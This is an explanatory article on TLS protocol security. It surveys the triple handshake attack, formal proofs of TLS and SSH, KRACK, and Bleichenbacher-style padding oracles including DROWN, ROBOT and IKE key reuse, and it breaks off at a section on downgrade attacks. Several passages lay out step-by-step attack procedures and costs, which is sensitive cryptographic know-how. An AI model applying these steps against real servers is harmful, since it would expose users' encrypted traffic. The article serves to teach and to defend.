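RFC 7627's resumption rules block this when both honest parties follow them. A browser should not try to resume a session that used the old formula. If it does anyway, it must include the *extended_master_secret* field in its ClientHello, and a server that sees this field must refuse to resume the session. If the attacker deletes the field in transit, the two transcripts differ, and the RFC 5746 check again detects the mismatch at renegotiation.

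If only the browser or the bank has been updated, safety depends on how the updated party handles the connection. Under the standard, it should refuse connections without the extension, but may accept them for compatibility. A client that resumes a session created with the old formula must disable renegotiation on that connection.

The protection also depends on the hash function. An attacker who could find two different transcripts with the same hash could make the master secrets equal again. TLS 1.2 uses SHA-256 or stronger, but earlier versions combine the weaker functions MD5 and SHA-1. The session hash leaves out anything sent after the ClientKeyExchange, such as a session ticket, an encrypted record that the server gives the client to use when resuming the session. RFC 7627 warns that an attacker might get a client to store the wrong ticket, but says that no attack using this was known.

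### Support and requirements today

The IETF's 2022 recommendations for using TLS require every TLS 1.2 implementation to support the extended master secret. They also advise against RSA key exchange and against Diffie-Hellman with a modulus chosen by the server, the two easiest ways to give two connections the same secret.

All major TLS libraries now turn the extension on by default, according to the Linux company Red Hat, but many older operating systems, Wi-Fi access points and home routers lack it. Most software still accepts connections without the extension, so these devices continue to work, but without its protection.

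The US government is stricter. Its standards agency, NIST, certifies cryptographic software under the FIPS 140-3 standard, and software submitted after 16 May 2023 must use the extended master secret with TLS 1.2. To meet the rule, Red Hat considered adding a function that applications could call to check whether a connection used the extension, but decided against it because it expected hardly any applications to call it. Instead, from version 9.2, its Linux system refuses TLS 1.2 connections without the extension when an administrator has switched on FIPS mode.

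This strictness prevents some connections. Red Hat's *TLS extension "Extended Master Secret" enforced on RHEL 9.2 and later* warns that these systems cannot connect to servers running RHEL 6 or 7. Administrators can turn the requirement off to allow such connections, but their systems then no longer comply with the government standard. The rule also led some manufacturers to add the extension late. F5's *Bug ID 1252093* (2023) records that the network equipment company added it to one of its TLS implementations after a request in February 2023, more than seven years after RFC 7627 appeared. Without a FIPS licence, F5's product still falls back to the old formula when a client doesn't support the new one.

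*The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) replaced both RFC 7627 and the TLS 1.2 specification in July 2026. It renames the extension "extended main secret" but leaves the label inside the formula unchanged, so old and new software still compute the same keys. TLS 1.3 doesn't need the extension because it always derives its keys from the transcript.

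## What had been proved about the protocols that failed?

When Marsh Ray found the renegotiation attack in August 2009, nobody had proved the complete TLS protocol secure. Researchers had analysed simplified versions for more than ten years, but none of these included renegotiation. The first proof for the unmodified protocol came out in 2012. A proof that covered renegotiation followed in 2013, a year before the triple handshake attack.

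### Analyses before 2009

The earliest studies used the symbolic model. In 1998, John Mitchell, Vitaly Shmatikov and Ulrich Stern analysed SSL 3.0 with Murφ, a program that tries every possible sequence of steps for a small number of clients and servers. They found a few anomalies in how SSL resumed sessions. This kind of search cannot rule out attacks that need more participants. In 1999, Lawrence Paulson used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove theorems about TLS for any number of participants. He concluded that resumption appeared safe even if an attacker had learned old session keys.

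Neither study modelled renegotiation. Paulson's conclusion about resumption is consistent with the 2014 triple handshake attack, because the theorems apply to a master secret shared by two honest parties, whereas the attack begins with a session that Alice opens with the attacker.

Two computational analyses followed in 2008, both later reviewed by Jager and colleagues. Morrissey, Smart and Warinschi proved the security of a truncated handshake that leaves its final messages unencrypted. They treated the hash function as a random oracle, an idealised function whose outputs are truly random. Gajek and colleagues analysed the handshake and the data encryption together, in a framework designed so that proofs survive composition, but their definition did not require the parties to authenticate each other, and they assumed a safer form of RSA padding than the one TLS uses. To extend their result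 from one session to many, they also relied on session identifiers that the parties had agreed in advance. TLS has no such identifiers, a gap that Küsters and Tuengerthal pointed out and that Bhargavan, Fournet and colleagues mention in *Proving the TLS Handshake Secure (As It Is)* (2014).

### A security definition that fits TLS

Most computational proofs of key exchange relied on the *Test* query, and required that the adversary be unable to tell the real session key from a random one. TLS 1.2 and earlier versions cannot meet this requirement, as Giesen and colleagues explain, because the last messages of the handshake already use the session key. The adversary can always win in three steps:

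1. It records the encrypted Finished message from a run of the protocol.
2. It makes the *Test* query and receives a possible key.
3. It tries to decrypt and check the Finished message with that key. If this works, the key is real.

A real attacker can't use this trick to read anyone's traffic, because they never receive a possible key to test. But the trick makes a proof under the usual definition impossible.

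Jager and colleagues dealt with the problem in two ways in 2012. They first proved the truncated handshake secure under the usual definition. For the unmodified protocol, they introduced another definition, authenticated and confidential channel establishment (ACCE), which requires the resulting channel to protect messages but doesn't require the key to look random.

In the ACCE game, each instance of the protocol flips a hidden coin. When the adversary submits two messages, the coin determines which one the instance encrypts. The adversary can also submit encrypted data for decryption, but the instance returns the contents only if the coin shows one particular side, the adversary has forged a message or changed the order of messages, and the decryption succeeds. The adversary therefore learns the coin if it can tell which of two messages an instance encrypted or get a single forgery accepted.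 It never receives a key, so the encrypted Finished message no longer helps it.

The proof shows that TLS with signed Diffie-Hellman meets this definition. For data encryption, it builds on a 2011 proof by Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton. It does not cover renegotiation, nor does it cover resumption or cross-protocol attacks, which the paper expressly excludes. Stebila (2014), in *Provable security of advanced properties of TLS and SSH*, points out that cipher suites with a correct ACCE proof were still vulnerable to the renegotiation attack. That attack had been public for almost three years when the proof was published, so nobody could have taken the proof as evidence that the attack was impossible.

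### RSA cipher suites and the separate-key assumption

In 2012, most TLS connections used RSA key exchange rather than Diffie-Hellman. Jager and colleagues thought RSA key exchange probably could not be proved secure without idealised assumptions. A proof seemed to require encryption that stays secure even if the attacker can have other encrypted messages decrypted, and Bleichenbacher had shown that the RSA padding in TLS does not provide this.

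*On the Security of the TLS Protocol* (Krawczyk, Paterson and Wee, 2013) avoids the problem by treating the handshake, including the Finished messages, as a key encapsulation mechanism, a method for sending a fresh secret to the holder of a private key. A server accepts an encrypted secret only if the client follows it with a correct Finished message. An attacker who does not know the secret cannot produce that message, and so cannot use the server to decrypt arbitrary RSA messages. The proof also covers connections in which only the server has a certificate.

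But the analysis covers one fixed cipher suite at a time. Bhargavan and colleagues note that it gives no guarantee if an attacker tricks the client and the server into using different algorithms. Stebila adds that the ACCE results of this period assume that each cipher suite has its own long-term key.

In January 2014, Bhargavan and colleagues examined 215 of the 500 most popular web domains and found that they accepted about 12 cipher suites on average. Around two thirds offered both suites that use RSA to encrypt and suites that use RSA to sign, and all of these used the same RSA key for both. The theorems were correct, but this key reuse violated one of their assumptions on most of the sites examined.

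### A model with renegotiation

Giesen and colleagues extended ACCE to cover renegotiation. In their model, a connection is a series of phases, each made up of a handshake and the data sent under its keys. The adversary can start new phases with the same or different long-term keys, and can ask for the session keys of any phase.

The basic security definition requires that whenever a party completes a handshake, its partner has a matching one. It does not constrain how the phases fit together. The definition for renegotiation also requires the matching handshake to be at the same position in the partner's series of phases, and all earlier handshakes and data to match. In the pizza attack, the server's second handshake matches Alice's first, so TLS without RFC 5746 fails this stronger definition.

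The weaker version of this requirement gives no guarantee if the adversary obtained a phase's session keys while that phase was still active. The stronger version requires the parties to detect changes to earlier data even then. RFC 5746 does not meet the stronger version because it compares only the handshakes. An adversary with the current keys can alter application data without affecting any handshake message, and the renegotiation still succeeds.

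To meet the stronger version, Giesen and colleagues added a fingerprint of past data to the client's *renegotiation_info* field:

```
client's field = client's previous check value
               + PRF(previous master secret, label,
                     Hash(encrypted records of the previous phase))
```

The server computes its own fingerprint from the records it has sent and received, and ends the handshake if the two fingerprints differ. Both sides can update the hash as records pass, so they don't need to store them. The method needs a reliable connection, so it does not suit DTLS, the variant of TLS for networks that may lose messages.

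| TLS with signed Diffie-Hellman | Weaker version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Without RFC 5746 | Fails | Fails |
| With RFC 5746 | Meets it | Fails |
| With RFC 5746 and the fingerprint | Meets it | Meets it |

Stebila, one of the authors, considered the weaker version "probably good enough" in practice. Someone who can already obtain live session keys has other ways to do harm.

The 2012 theorem could not simply be carried over to the repaired protocol. RFC 5746 changes the hello messages, and it reuses the Finished values, which the original proof did not allow the adversary to see. Giesen and colleagues therefore gave the adversary two new powers: it could put any text into the hello messages, and it could learn the Finished values once a handshake was complete. The old proof then needed only small changes. The final theorem has a simple form:

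```
chance of breaking weak renegotiation security
    ≤ chance of breaking the individual phases
    + chance of breaking the PRF
```

The PRF appears because of how RFC 5746 works. If two parties complete a renegotiation although their previous handshakes differed, they must have computed the same check values from different transcripts, which a secure PRF makes extremely unlikely.

### Why the theorem survived the 2014 attack

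The triple handshake attack defeats RFC 5746 without any such coincidence. Alice and the bank have equal check values because their transcripts of the resumption are identical. They disagree only about the original session, which took place on an earlier connection.

The model of Giesen and colleagues does not include resumption. Every phase starts with a full key exchange, and separate connections share only long-term keys. An attacker in this model cannot carry a master secret from one connection to another, so the second of the three handshakes cannot occur. The theorem is still correct, but it applies only to TLS without resumption.

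The paper lists resumption as an open problem and suggests that the multi-phase model may be the right one for studying it. That turned out to be only partly true, because the model would also have to let connections share master secrets. When connections share them, the triple handshake attack becomes possible, and TLS with RFC 5746 fails even the weaker version of the requirement.

Using the fingerprint would probably have stopped the simplest form of the attack. The bank received a request that Alice's browser never sent, so the bank's fingerprint would have differed from the browser's.

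Automated tools found both attacks once their users added the missing features to their models. Giesen and colleagues report that Rati Gelashvili, then a bachelor's student at ETH Zurich, used a tool called Scyther to find the renegotiation attack in 2012. Another tool, ProVerif, found the triple handshake attack in later models that combined renegotiation with resumption.

### miTLS: several algorithms and linked handshakes

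By the summer of 2014, a few months after the triple handshake attack, Bhargavan and colleagues had published a proof that covered resumption, renegotiation and a choice of algorithms. Some of them had also worked on the attack. The proof is for miTLS, a working implementation of TLS written so that software tools can verify it. The miTLS handshake takes up 3,600 lines of code.

In the model, each connection runs a series of handshakes, some of which can resume sessions from other connections. The adversary can start full or abbreviated handshakes and influence which algorithms the parties choose.

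The theorem gives guarantees only for safe handshakes. A full handshake is safe if the chosen algorithms are strong and the keys involved belong to honest parties. A resumed handshake is safe if its algorithms are strong and the original session was safe. Users of the theorem decide which algorithms to assume are strong. The guarantees hold for handshakes that use these algorithms, even if the same server also accepts weaker ones. By contrast, the earlier proofs required everyone to fix one cipher suite in advance.

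When a safe handshake completes, the two parties agree on its details and on every earlier handshake on that connection, including unsafe ones. If one of those handshakes resumed an older session, they also agree on which session it was, but they have a guarantee about its contents only if that session was itself safe.

The theorem does not rule out the triple handshake attack. In that attack, Alice opens the original session with the attacker, so that session is unsafe. When she renegotiates with the bank, the theorem guarantees that both sides saw the same resumption, but not that they have the same certificate on record for the original session. Bhargavan and colleagues state that a stronger guarantee across connections would be false for TLS because of this attack. They left analyzing a repair to later work.

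The proof also gives no guarantee for servers that use one RSA key for both signing and decryption, because it treats such a key as if the attacker already had it. The paper sketches definitions that could cover these keys, but does not assess whether TLS meets them. The proof also leaves out certificate checking and elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman, which 44% of the sites examined in the paper supported.

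The researchers used EasyCrypt, a tool that verifies cryptographic proofs by computer, to check the part of the proof about how the parties establish the master secret. In doing so, they found small, previously unnoticed errors in their own handwritten draft and in the proof by Krawczyk and colleagues, who corrected theirs. The errors did not change the overall result.

### SSH with a shared signing key

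The remote-login protocol SSH also lets servers choose among many algorithms, and servers normally sign with the same key whichever they choose. In *Multi-ciphersuite security of the Secure Shell (SSH) protocol* (2014), Bergsma, Dowling and colleagues asked whether reusing the key this way is safe.

Nobody could have proved that individually secure cipher suites always remain secure when they share a key, because TLS is a counterexample. A TLS 1.2 server signs its Diffie-Hellman values without stating which kind of Diffie-Hellman they belong to, so an attacker can sometimes pass off a signature made for one cipher suite as a signature for another.

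The researchers therefore set a stricter test for each suite. As Stebila, who worked on the proof, describes it, the adversary gets an extra oracle that signs messages the adversary chooses with the server's key, as the server would when using its other suites. The oracle refuses only messages that could belong to the suite under analysis. If the suite is still secure, signatures from the other suites don't help an attacker break it. A collection of suites can safely share one key if every suite passes this test and none needs a signature that another suite's oracle would refuse.

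Bergsma and colleagues proved that SSH with signed Diffie-Hellman remains secure when several cipher suites share a signing key. They could prove this because SSH's signatures cover an unambiguous description of the chosen cipher suite. According to Stebila, the result also extends to sharing the key with an unrelated protocol, as long as neither protocol's signed messages can be mistaken for the other's.

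### Wi-Fi and the key that was installed twice

The best-known case outside TLS is KRACK (key reinstallation attack), which Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published in October 2017. It affects WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks at the time. Changhua He and colleagues, including Mitchell, had proved the main WPA2 handshake secure in 2005.

In this handshake, a device and an access point exchange four messages to agree on a session key. The device installs the key after the third message and replies with the fourth. If the access point does not receive the reply, it resends the third message, so an attacker can cause a resend by blocking the reply. Many devices then installed the same key again, which reset the counter that numbers their encrypted packets.

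WPA2's usual encryption combines each packet with a stream of bytes computed from the key and the packet number. After the reset, the device reuses the same numbers, and therefore the same streams. An attacker who knows or guesses the contents of one packet can work out its stream and use it to decrypt another packet with the same number.

It had been proved that an attacker cannot learn the session key or impersonate either party in the handshake, and both properties still hold. The models did not include the step where a device installs the key, so no proof could cover whether this happens only once. Manufacturers fixed the problem by stopping devices from reinstalling a key already in use, and repaired devices could still connect to unrepaired ones.

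The encryption of data in TLS had also been proved secure before it was attacked. Kenneth Paterson co-wrote the 2011 proof, and in 2013 he and Nadhem AlFardan published the Lucky 13 attack, which recovers encrypted data by measuring small differences in how long a server takes to reject altered messages. In the model used for that kind of proof, decryption returns the same error for every invalid message, and timing is not included. Royal Holloway, the university where the two worked, explained in its answers to questions about the attack that the proof depended on an assumption, and that the TLS standard's advice on avoiding such leaks did not remove every difference in timing.

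### Do such proofs mislead people?

Vanhoef and Piessens argued that formal proofs may be counterproductive, because researchers can lose interest in checking real software once a protocol is considered verified. Twelve years after the proof for WPA2, they discovered from reading code that devices reinstalled keys. A reader could have found the fault from the proof alone only by noticing that the model lacked a step.

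The charge is weaker for TLS. No complete proof existed before the 2009 attack, the 2012 proof explicitly excluded resumption, and the 2013 paper called it an open problem. Researchers could have started there when looking for the next weakness. The triple handshake attack came out of work on a proof.

These warnings help only people who read them. Stebila describes the secure channel as the point where cryptographers finish and security practitioners begin. A practitioner who hears that TLS provides a secure channel will probably not hear that the proof left out resumption or assumed separate keys. People are misled mostly at this handover, so a short list of the excluded features would help a practitioner more than the theorem itself.

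Stebila also criticises ACCE itself because its definitions are large and each new feature requires a modified definition and a new proof for every cipher suite. But Stebila also notes that ACCE led to a proof of the full TLS protocol after a decade without one, and that at least five research teams have used it, including for payment cards and QUIC, a newer transport protocol.

The security analysis also has to be redone whenever a protocol changes. In April 2022, OpenSSH, a widely used version of SSH, switched by default to a key exchange designed to resist quantum computers. *Post-Quantum Cryptographic Analysis of SSH* reports that no comprehensive analysis of the new version had been published, and that some earlier research had examined the new key exchange only in isolation.

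## How can an obsolete server expose another server's traffic?

The 2013 proof for RSA key exchange in TLS assumes that a server uses its private key only for the cipher suite under analysis. But administrators often install one key on several servers, some of which run much older software. In March 2016, researchers disclosed DROWN, an attack that decrypts modern TLS connections by exploiting any server that has the same key and still accepts SSL 2.0 (SSLv2), a 1995 predecessor of TLS. The two servers need nothing else in common, so one may handle web traffic and the other mail.

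DROWN builds on the padding attack that Daniel Bleichenbacher published in 1998.

### Bleichenbacher's attack

The server's RSA public key consists of a modulus n and an exponent e. Before encrypting the premaster secret, the client pads it to the length of n, following a standard called PKCS #1 v1.5. It then treats the padded bytes as one large number m and computes the ciphertext c = m^e mod n. The padded bytes look like this:

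```
00 02 | at least 8 random non-zero bytes | 00 | premaster secret (48 bytes)
```

With a 2048-bit key, the block is 256 bytes long, and 205 of them are random filler. After decrypting, the server checks that the block begins with 00 02, looks for the next zero byte and takes everything after it as the secret.

Bleichenbacher (1998), in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS #1*, noticed that an SSL 3.0 server sent an error message and closed the connection if the decrypted message was not in PKCS #1 format, but otherwise continued the handshake. An attacker who sends an invented ciphertext can't complete the handshake without knowing the secret inside. But the server has already revealed whether the padding was correct, so it acts as an oracle for its private key.

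Suppose an attacker has recorded the ciphertext c from Alice's connection to her bank. The attacker picks a number s and sends the bank c·s^e mod n. Since c is m^e mod n, this equals (m·s)^e mod n, and the bank decrypts it to m·s mod n. The attacker has multiplied the hidden number m by s without knowing m.

If the bank accepts the result, the attacker learns roughly how large it is. Let k be the length of n in bytes and let B = 2^(8(k−2)). A number whose first two bytes are 00 02 is at least 2B and less than 3B, so for some whole number r:

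```
2B ≤ m·s − r·n < 3B

and therefore    (2B + r·n) / s  ≤  m  <  (3B + r·n) / s
```

Here r is the number of times n must be subtracted from m·s. The attacker doesn't know r, but most values of r would put m outside the range that earlier answers allow. After two or three accepted multipliers, usually only one interval remains. The attacker then chooses larger multipliers so each accepted one cuts the interval roughly in half.

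A toy version shows the narrowing. Let n = 3233 and B = 100, so that the bank accepts decrypted numbers from 200 to 299, and let the hidden number be 249. Multipliers from 2 to 10 can't succeed, because the product is always above 299 but below n. The attacker starts at 11:

| Multiplier s | Bank's reaction | What the attacker can conclude | Possible values of m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 12, 13 | Error | Nothing useful | 200 to 299 |
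| 14 | Continues | 14m is 3233 plus 200 to 299 | 246 to 252 |
| 40 | Continues | 40m is 3 × 3233 plus 200 to 299 | 248 or 249 |
| 92 | Continues | 92m is 7 × 3233 plus 200 to 299 | 249 |

With real keys, nearly all multipliers fail at first, because only about one number in 65,000 begins with the right two bytes. Bleichenbacher estimated that attacking a 1024-bit key would take about a million (2^20) messages. In tests with 512-bit and 1024-bit keys, the attack needed between 300,000 and 2 million messages. The attacker then has the premaster secret, derives the traffic keys from it and reads the recorded connection.

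The attacker gets the result of applying the bank's private key once to a number of their choice, but never learns the key itself. RSA signing is the same mathematical operation as RSA decryption, so the attacker can also forge a signature this way. A forgery needs an extra step at the start, because the number to be signed lacks encryption padding. The attacker multiplies it by random values until the server accepts the product, continues as before, and divides the random value out at the end.

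### The countermeasure in TLS

The designers of TLS kept the padding, but told servers to continue with a random premaster secret when the padding is wrong. In TLS 1.2 and earlier, the client has to send its Finished message before the server sends anything under the new keys. An attacker who doesn't know the premaster secret can't compute a correct Finished message, so the handshake fails at the same point whether the server is using the decrypted secret or a random one.

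The 2013 proof by Krawczyk and colleagues depends on the same message order. The countermeasure works only if every server with that key waits for the client, and if an outside observer can't tell the two cases apart, even by timing.

### DROWN step by step

When a client sends an SSLv2 server an RSA-encrypted key, the server immediately replies with a ServerVerify message (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, *DROWN*, 2016). This message contains a random value that the client chose earlier, encrypted under a key derived from the one the client sent.

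SSLv2 also supports deliberately weak "export" ciphers, a legacy of US export rules. With these, the client sends 11 of the 16 key bytes unencrypted and protects only the other five with RSA. Five bytes are 40 bits, so there are 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and an attacker can try them all. This gives the attacker a way to test any ciphertext:

1. Send the ciphertext to the SSLv2 server and record the ServerVerify reply.
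2. Try all values of the five secret bytes until one of them decrypts the reply correctly.
3. Connect again, send the same ciphertext and try the same five bytes on the new reply.

If the padding is correct, the server decrypts the same five bytes both times and the second test succeeds. If the padding is wrong, the server picks new random bytes for each connection, so the second test fails. This countermeasure was meant to hide the result of the padding check, but here it reveals the result. A successful test also gives the attacker the last five bytes of the decrypted number, which is far more than the yes-or-no answer in Bleichenbacher's attack.

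A TLS ciphertext contains a 48-byte secret, but the SSLv2 server accepts only five bytes after the padding. The attacker therefore has to convert the message without knowing its contents, by multiplying the hidden number m by a fraction such as 7/8. Any number can be "divided" by 8 in arithmetic modulo n, and if m is a multiple of 8, the result is exactly m/8. Seven eighths of m is still close to m, so it often begins with 00 02 as well, but the later bytes change unpredictably. If the sixth byte from the end becomes zero and no earlier byte of the padding does, the result is a valid SSLv2 message.

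For a 2048-bit key, the fraction 7/8 works on about one TLS ciphertext in 7,774. The attacker improves the odds by trying several fractions on each of many ciphertexts. The whole attack then runs as follows:

1. The attacker records about 1,000 TLS handshakes that use RSA key exchange.
2. The attacker tries about ten fractions on each ciphertext, with two SSLv2 connections per attempt, until the server accepts one. This takes about 20,000 connections.
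3. The server's answer reveals the last five bytes of the accepted number. By multiplying by 2^−40 modulo n, the attacker moves this knowledge to the front of the number, where it narrows the range of possible values.
4. The attacker continues with Bleichenbacher's method, which takes about 20,000 more connections.
5. The attacker reverses all the multiplications and obtains the premaster secret of one of the recorded handshakes.

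Most of the computing goes into step 2, where each attempt requires a search through the 2^40 values. After that, the attacker can calculate some or all of the five bytes in advance. The whole attack takes about 2^50 trial decryptions, roughly a million billion. Aviram and colleagues wrote a program that tested 515 million keys per second on each graphics processor. It finished in under 18 hours on 40 processors worth about $18,000, and in under 8 hours on 200 machines rented from Amazon, which cost $440.

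The attacker can't choose which of the 1,000 connections to decrypt. But if they all come from Alice's browser, any of them may contain her password or login cookie. The attacker can wait for enough connections, or place a script on a web page that makes her browser connect to the bank repeatedly.

Alice's browser and the bank's web server may both be fully up to date. The attacker listens to their connections but sends messages only to the SSLv2 server. Alice never uses SSLv2, so disabling it in her browser wouldn't protect her.

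### One server in three

Before DROWN, many people thought it harmless to leave SSLv2 enabled, despite its well-known weaknesses, because modern clients no longer used it. Mail administrators also had a reason to keep it, because mail servers often send a message unencrypted if they can't agree on encryption, and even a weak protocol seemed better than none.

In early 2016, Aviram and colleagues scanned the whole internet for servers that accepted SSLv2, and for other servers that used the same RSA keys:

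| Servers | Accepted SSLv2 themselves | Exposed to DROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Web (HTTPS), all | 17% | 33% |
| Web, with certificates that browsers trust | 10% | 22% |
| Mail (SMTP, port 25), all | 28% | 50% |
| Mail (SMTP, port 25), with trusted certificates | 18% | 63% |

Nearly half of the 11.4 million exposed web servers did not accept SSLv2 and were at risk only because another server had the same key. Organisations often reuse a key to make it simpler to share traffic between machines. Some administrators also seem not to understand what the key does, since many kept the old key when they replaced their certificates after the Heartbleed bug, which could leak private keys.

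Some administrators also believed they had disabled SSLv2. The OpenSSL developers removed its cipher suites from the default list in 2010 but left the protocol enabled. Because of a bug, a client could still select suites that the server had not offered, including the export ciphers.

A second OpenSSL bug greatly reduced the work the attack required. With full-strength ciphers, an SSLv2 client should send no key bytes unencrypted. Until March 2015, OpenSSL accepted unencrypted key bytes anyway and used them in place of the encrypted ones. If the attacker supplied all 16 bytes of a key, the server used that key when the ciphertext was correctly padded and a random key when it was not. The attacker could tell which key was in use with one connection and one trial decryption. To read the encrypted bytes as well, the attacker supplied 15 bytes and guessed the remaining one from 256 possibilities,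 then supplied 14, and so on.

With this flaw, the attack took less than a minute on an ordinary computer, fast enough to interfere with a live connection, since most browsers wait up to a minute for a handshake. The attacker can pose as the bank, select RSA key exchange even if Alice's browser and the bank would both prefer Diffie-Hellman, and recover the secret in time on about one connection in 100. About 26% of web servers were exposed to this version of the attack. The flaw had been in OpenSSL since at least 1998, and a programmer had removed it by accident while fixing something else.

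After the disclosure, the OpenSSL developers made it impossible to configure a server so that it allowed DROWN. Operators had to switch off SSLv2 on every machine that held the key, or give the old machine a different key. A different key protects recorded traffic but doesn't always prevent impersonation. A certificate normally doesn't state which protocol it is for, so an attacker on a live connection can show Alice the old server's certificate if it contains the bank's name.

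### Forged signatures in protocols without RSA encryption

Removing RSA encryption from a new protocol does not protect that protocol if the server still offers RSA encryption in an old one with the same key. Jager, Schwenk and Somorovsky (2015) showed this in *On the Security of TLS 1.3 and QUIC Against Weaknesses in PKCS#1*, a year before DROWN and while TLS 1.3 was still a draft. They considered a client that supports only TLS 1.3 and a server that uses one RSA certificate for both TLS 1.3 and TLS 1.2. If the TLS 1.2 side leaks the result of its padding check, an attacker can use the leak to forge the server's TLS 1.3 signature.

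In TLS 1.3, the server signs a hash of the handshake so far, which includes fresh random values from both sides, so the attacker has to forge a new signature for each connection before the client gives up. Jager, Schwenk and Somorovsky had no TLS 1.3 software to test because none existed yet, so they used TLS 1.2 with signed Diffie-Hellman instead. They also modified the server to leak as much as possible. With a 1024-bit key, the forgery took less than 30 seconds. The best published attacks on unmodified software took about 20 hours, so the researchers did not consider this attack practical at the time.

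The attack was much more dangerous for QUIC, the transport protocol that Google was then testing in its Chrome browser. In Google's original version, the server signed a configuration message containing its Diffie-Hellman value and an expiry date, but nothing from the client. An attacker could spend days forging one such message with a distant expiry date and then impersonate the server to any number of clients, almost as if they had the private key.

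The server did not need to support QUIC. Aviram and colleagues point out that an attacker could tell a browser, over an unencrypted connection, that a site used QUIC, and the browser would try it on the next visit. They calculated that forging a configuration message through an ordinary SSLv2 server would cost about $9.5 million in rented computing. With the OpenSSL flaw, it would take about 34 million connections and very little computing. In response, Google planned to add a random value from the client to the signed message and to disable QUIC for servers not on an approved list.

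The textbook remedy for both protocols is key separation, with one key for each version. Jager, Schwenk and Somorovsky explain why this was hard. A basic RSA certificate does not say which TLS version it belongs to, so a TLS 1.3 client would accept the certificate meant for TLS 1.2, and the attacker could still use the weaker key. They considered the best practical solution to be certificates that restrict a key to either signing or encryption. But OpenSSL had no obvious way to use different RSA certificates for different versions, and the popular web server nginx allowed only one certificate. Switching off the older versions would have kept older clients from connecting.

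### The same fault in VPN equipment

Companies often connect their offices with VPNs based on IPsec, which encrypts all traffic between two sites. The two ends agree on keys using the Internet Key Exchange (IKE) protocol. IKEv2 replaced the original 1998 version, IKEv1, in 2005, but most equipment still supports both.

IKEv1 includes two login methods in which each side encrypts a random number with the other's RSA key, using PKCS #1 v1.5 padding. IKEv2 lacks these methods and relies on signatures or shared passwords. Felsch, Grothe and colleagues (2018), in *The Dangers of Key Reuse*, found that equipment from Cisco, Huawei, Clavister and ZyXEL revealed whether the padding was correct. The devices commonly used one RSA key for everything, and the Huawei device also used it for SSH.

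An attacker who wants to pose as device B to device A can proceed as follows:

1. The attacker starts an IKEv2 handshake with A and stops at the point where A expects B's signature.
2. While A waits, the attacker opens many IKEv1 handshakes with B and uses B's reactions to forge the signature.
3. The attacker sends the forged signature to A, which accepts the attacker as B.

A Cisco router waits for up to 240 seconds. The tested model could answer about 850 messages per second with a 1024-bit key, or 204,000 in that time. The forgery needed about 509,000 on average, but the number varies widely, and 22% of the simulated attacks stayed within the limit. An attacker who runs out of time can start again.

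These success rates come from a simulation of the router. In a related attack on IKEv1, Felsch and colleagues recovered a secret from the real device with only about 19,000 messages, but this took 13 minutes, well over the 60-second limit, because the router became very slow after several thousand handshakes. The attack works in principle on this hardware, but the experiment does not show that it would have succeeded in time. More powerful equipment, or several devices with the same key, would make it easier.

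The Clavister and ZyXEL devices did not officially support login by encryption. Their manuals did not mention it and their settings offered no way to turn it on, but both devices still processed its messages and returned different errors for good and bad padding. An administrator who had read all the documentation and chosen only IKEv2 signatures could not have known that the devices also used the key for decryption.

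Cisco, Huawei and Clavister fixed the fault or removed the login method. ZyXEL fixed its newer models but not the old one the researchers had tested. Felsch and colleagues recommend disabling login by encryption on all devices. They add that giving a device separate keys is not enough, because every device that checks a signature must also distinguish keys by purpose.

### How common are these servers now?

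DROWN could make a server leak even if it implemented the countermeasure correctly, but many other servers leaked because their programmers had made mistakes implementing it. In 2017, *The ROBOT Attack*, by Böck, Somorovsky and Young, reported that slight variations on the 1998 attack worked against 27 of the 100 most popular web domains, including Facebook and PayPal. At least seven manufacturers had sold vulnerable products.

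Bleichenbacher had relied on different error messages. Böck and colleagues also looked for timeouts, dropped connections and duplicate errors, and they found more vulnerable servers by leaving out the last messages of the handshake. To prove the attack worked, they used it to sign a short text with Facebook's private key. WhatsApp's main website was not vulnerable itself, but several other servers were, and they had a certificate valid for every address under whatsapp.com. An attacker could have used that certificate to impersonate the main site.

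Böck and colleagues blame the TLS designers' decision to keep the old padding and add countermeasures. Researchers found gaps in the first countermeasures, so the designers added more, until the instructions in the TLS 1.2 standard became "incredibly complex". Böck and colleagues advised disabling RSA encryption altogether. The network company Cloudflare told them that only about 1% of its connections still used it. Owners of one discontinued line of Cisco devices could not disable it, because the devices supported nothing else and Cisco did not plan to update them.

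The ROBOT scan did not look for timing differences. In 2023, a researcher at Red Hat showed that these differences still made the 1998 attack possible. This work is known as the Marvin attack and was covered in iTnews' *"Marvin" breathes new life into Bleichenbacher's timing oracle attack*. *Implementation Guidance for the PKCS #1 RSA Cryptography Specification* (Kario, 2024), a draft for the internet standards bodies, proposes deprecating this kind of RSA encryption. For software that has to keep it, the draft describes a different method of removing the padding, which is intended to prevent such leaks.

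Using data from the search engine Shodan, the SANS Internet Storm Center reported in 2023 that the share of web servers accepting SSLv2 had fallen from 1.43% to about 0.35% in two years. In 2024, it put the share at 0.307%, or about 492,000 servers. That was 28,000 more servers than a year earlier, although Shodan may have become better at finding them. These figures leave out mail servers, where SSLv2 was more common in 2016, and servers that reject SSLv2 but share a key with one that accepts it.

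## How can an attacker make both sides choose weak cryptography?

In a downgrade attack, the attacker interferes with the victim's connection so that the two parties use a weaker protocol version or algorithm than the best one both support. In DROWN, by contrast, the attacker exploits an obsolete server and leaves the victim's connection alone. Researchers disclosed the two best-known downgrade attacks, FREAK and Logjam, in March and May 2015. Both reduce a connection to 512-bit keys, a size that dates from US export rules of the 1990s.

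### A check that depends on its own subject

A client and a server have to choose their algorithms before they share any keys, so the client sends its list of cipher suites unprotected, and anyone on the network path can edit it. SSL 2.0 never checked the list afterwards. SSL 3.0 and TLS added Finished messages, whose check values expose any difference between the client's and server's transcripts of the handshake.

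But the check values in the Finished messages depend on the master secret, which comes from the key exchange that the parties have just negotiated. Suppose an attacker steers Alice and her bank towards a key exchange that the attacker can break in a minute. If the attacker learns the master secret before the handshake ends, the attacker can compute the check value that Alice's browser expects and hide the change. The Finished messages therefore protect the negotiation only if even the weakest key exchange that an attacker can bring about takes longer to break than the handshake lasts.

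### Export-grade keys

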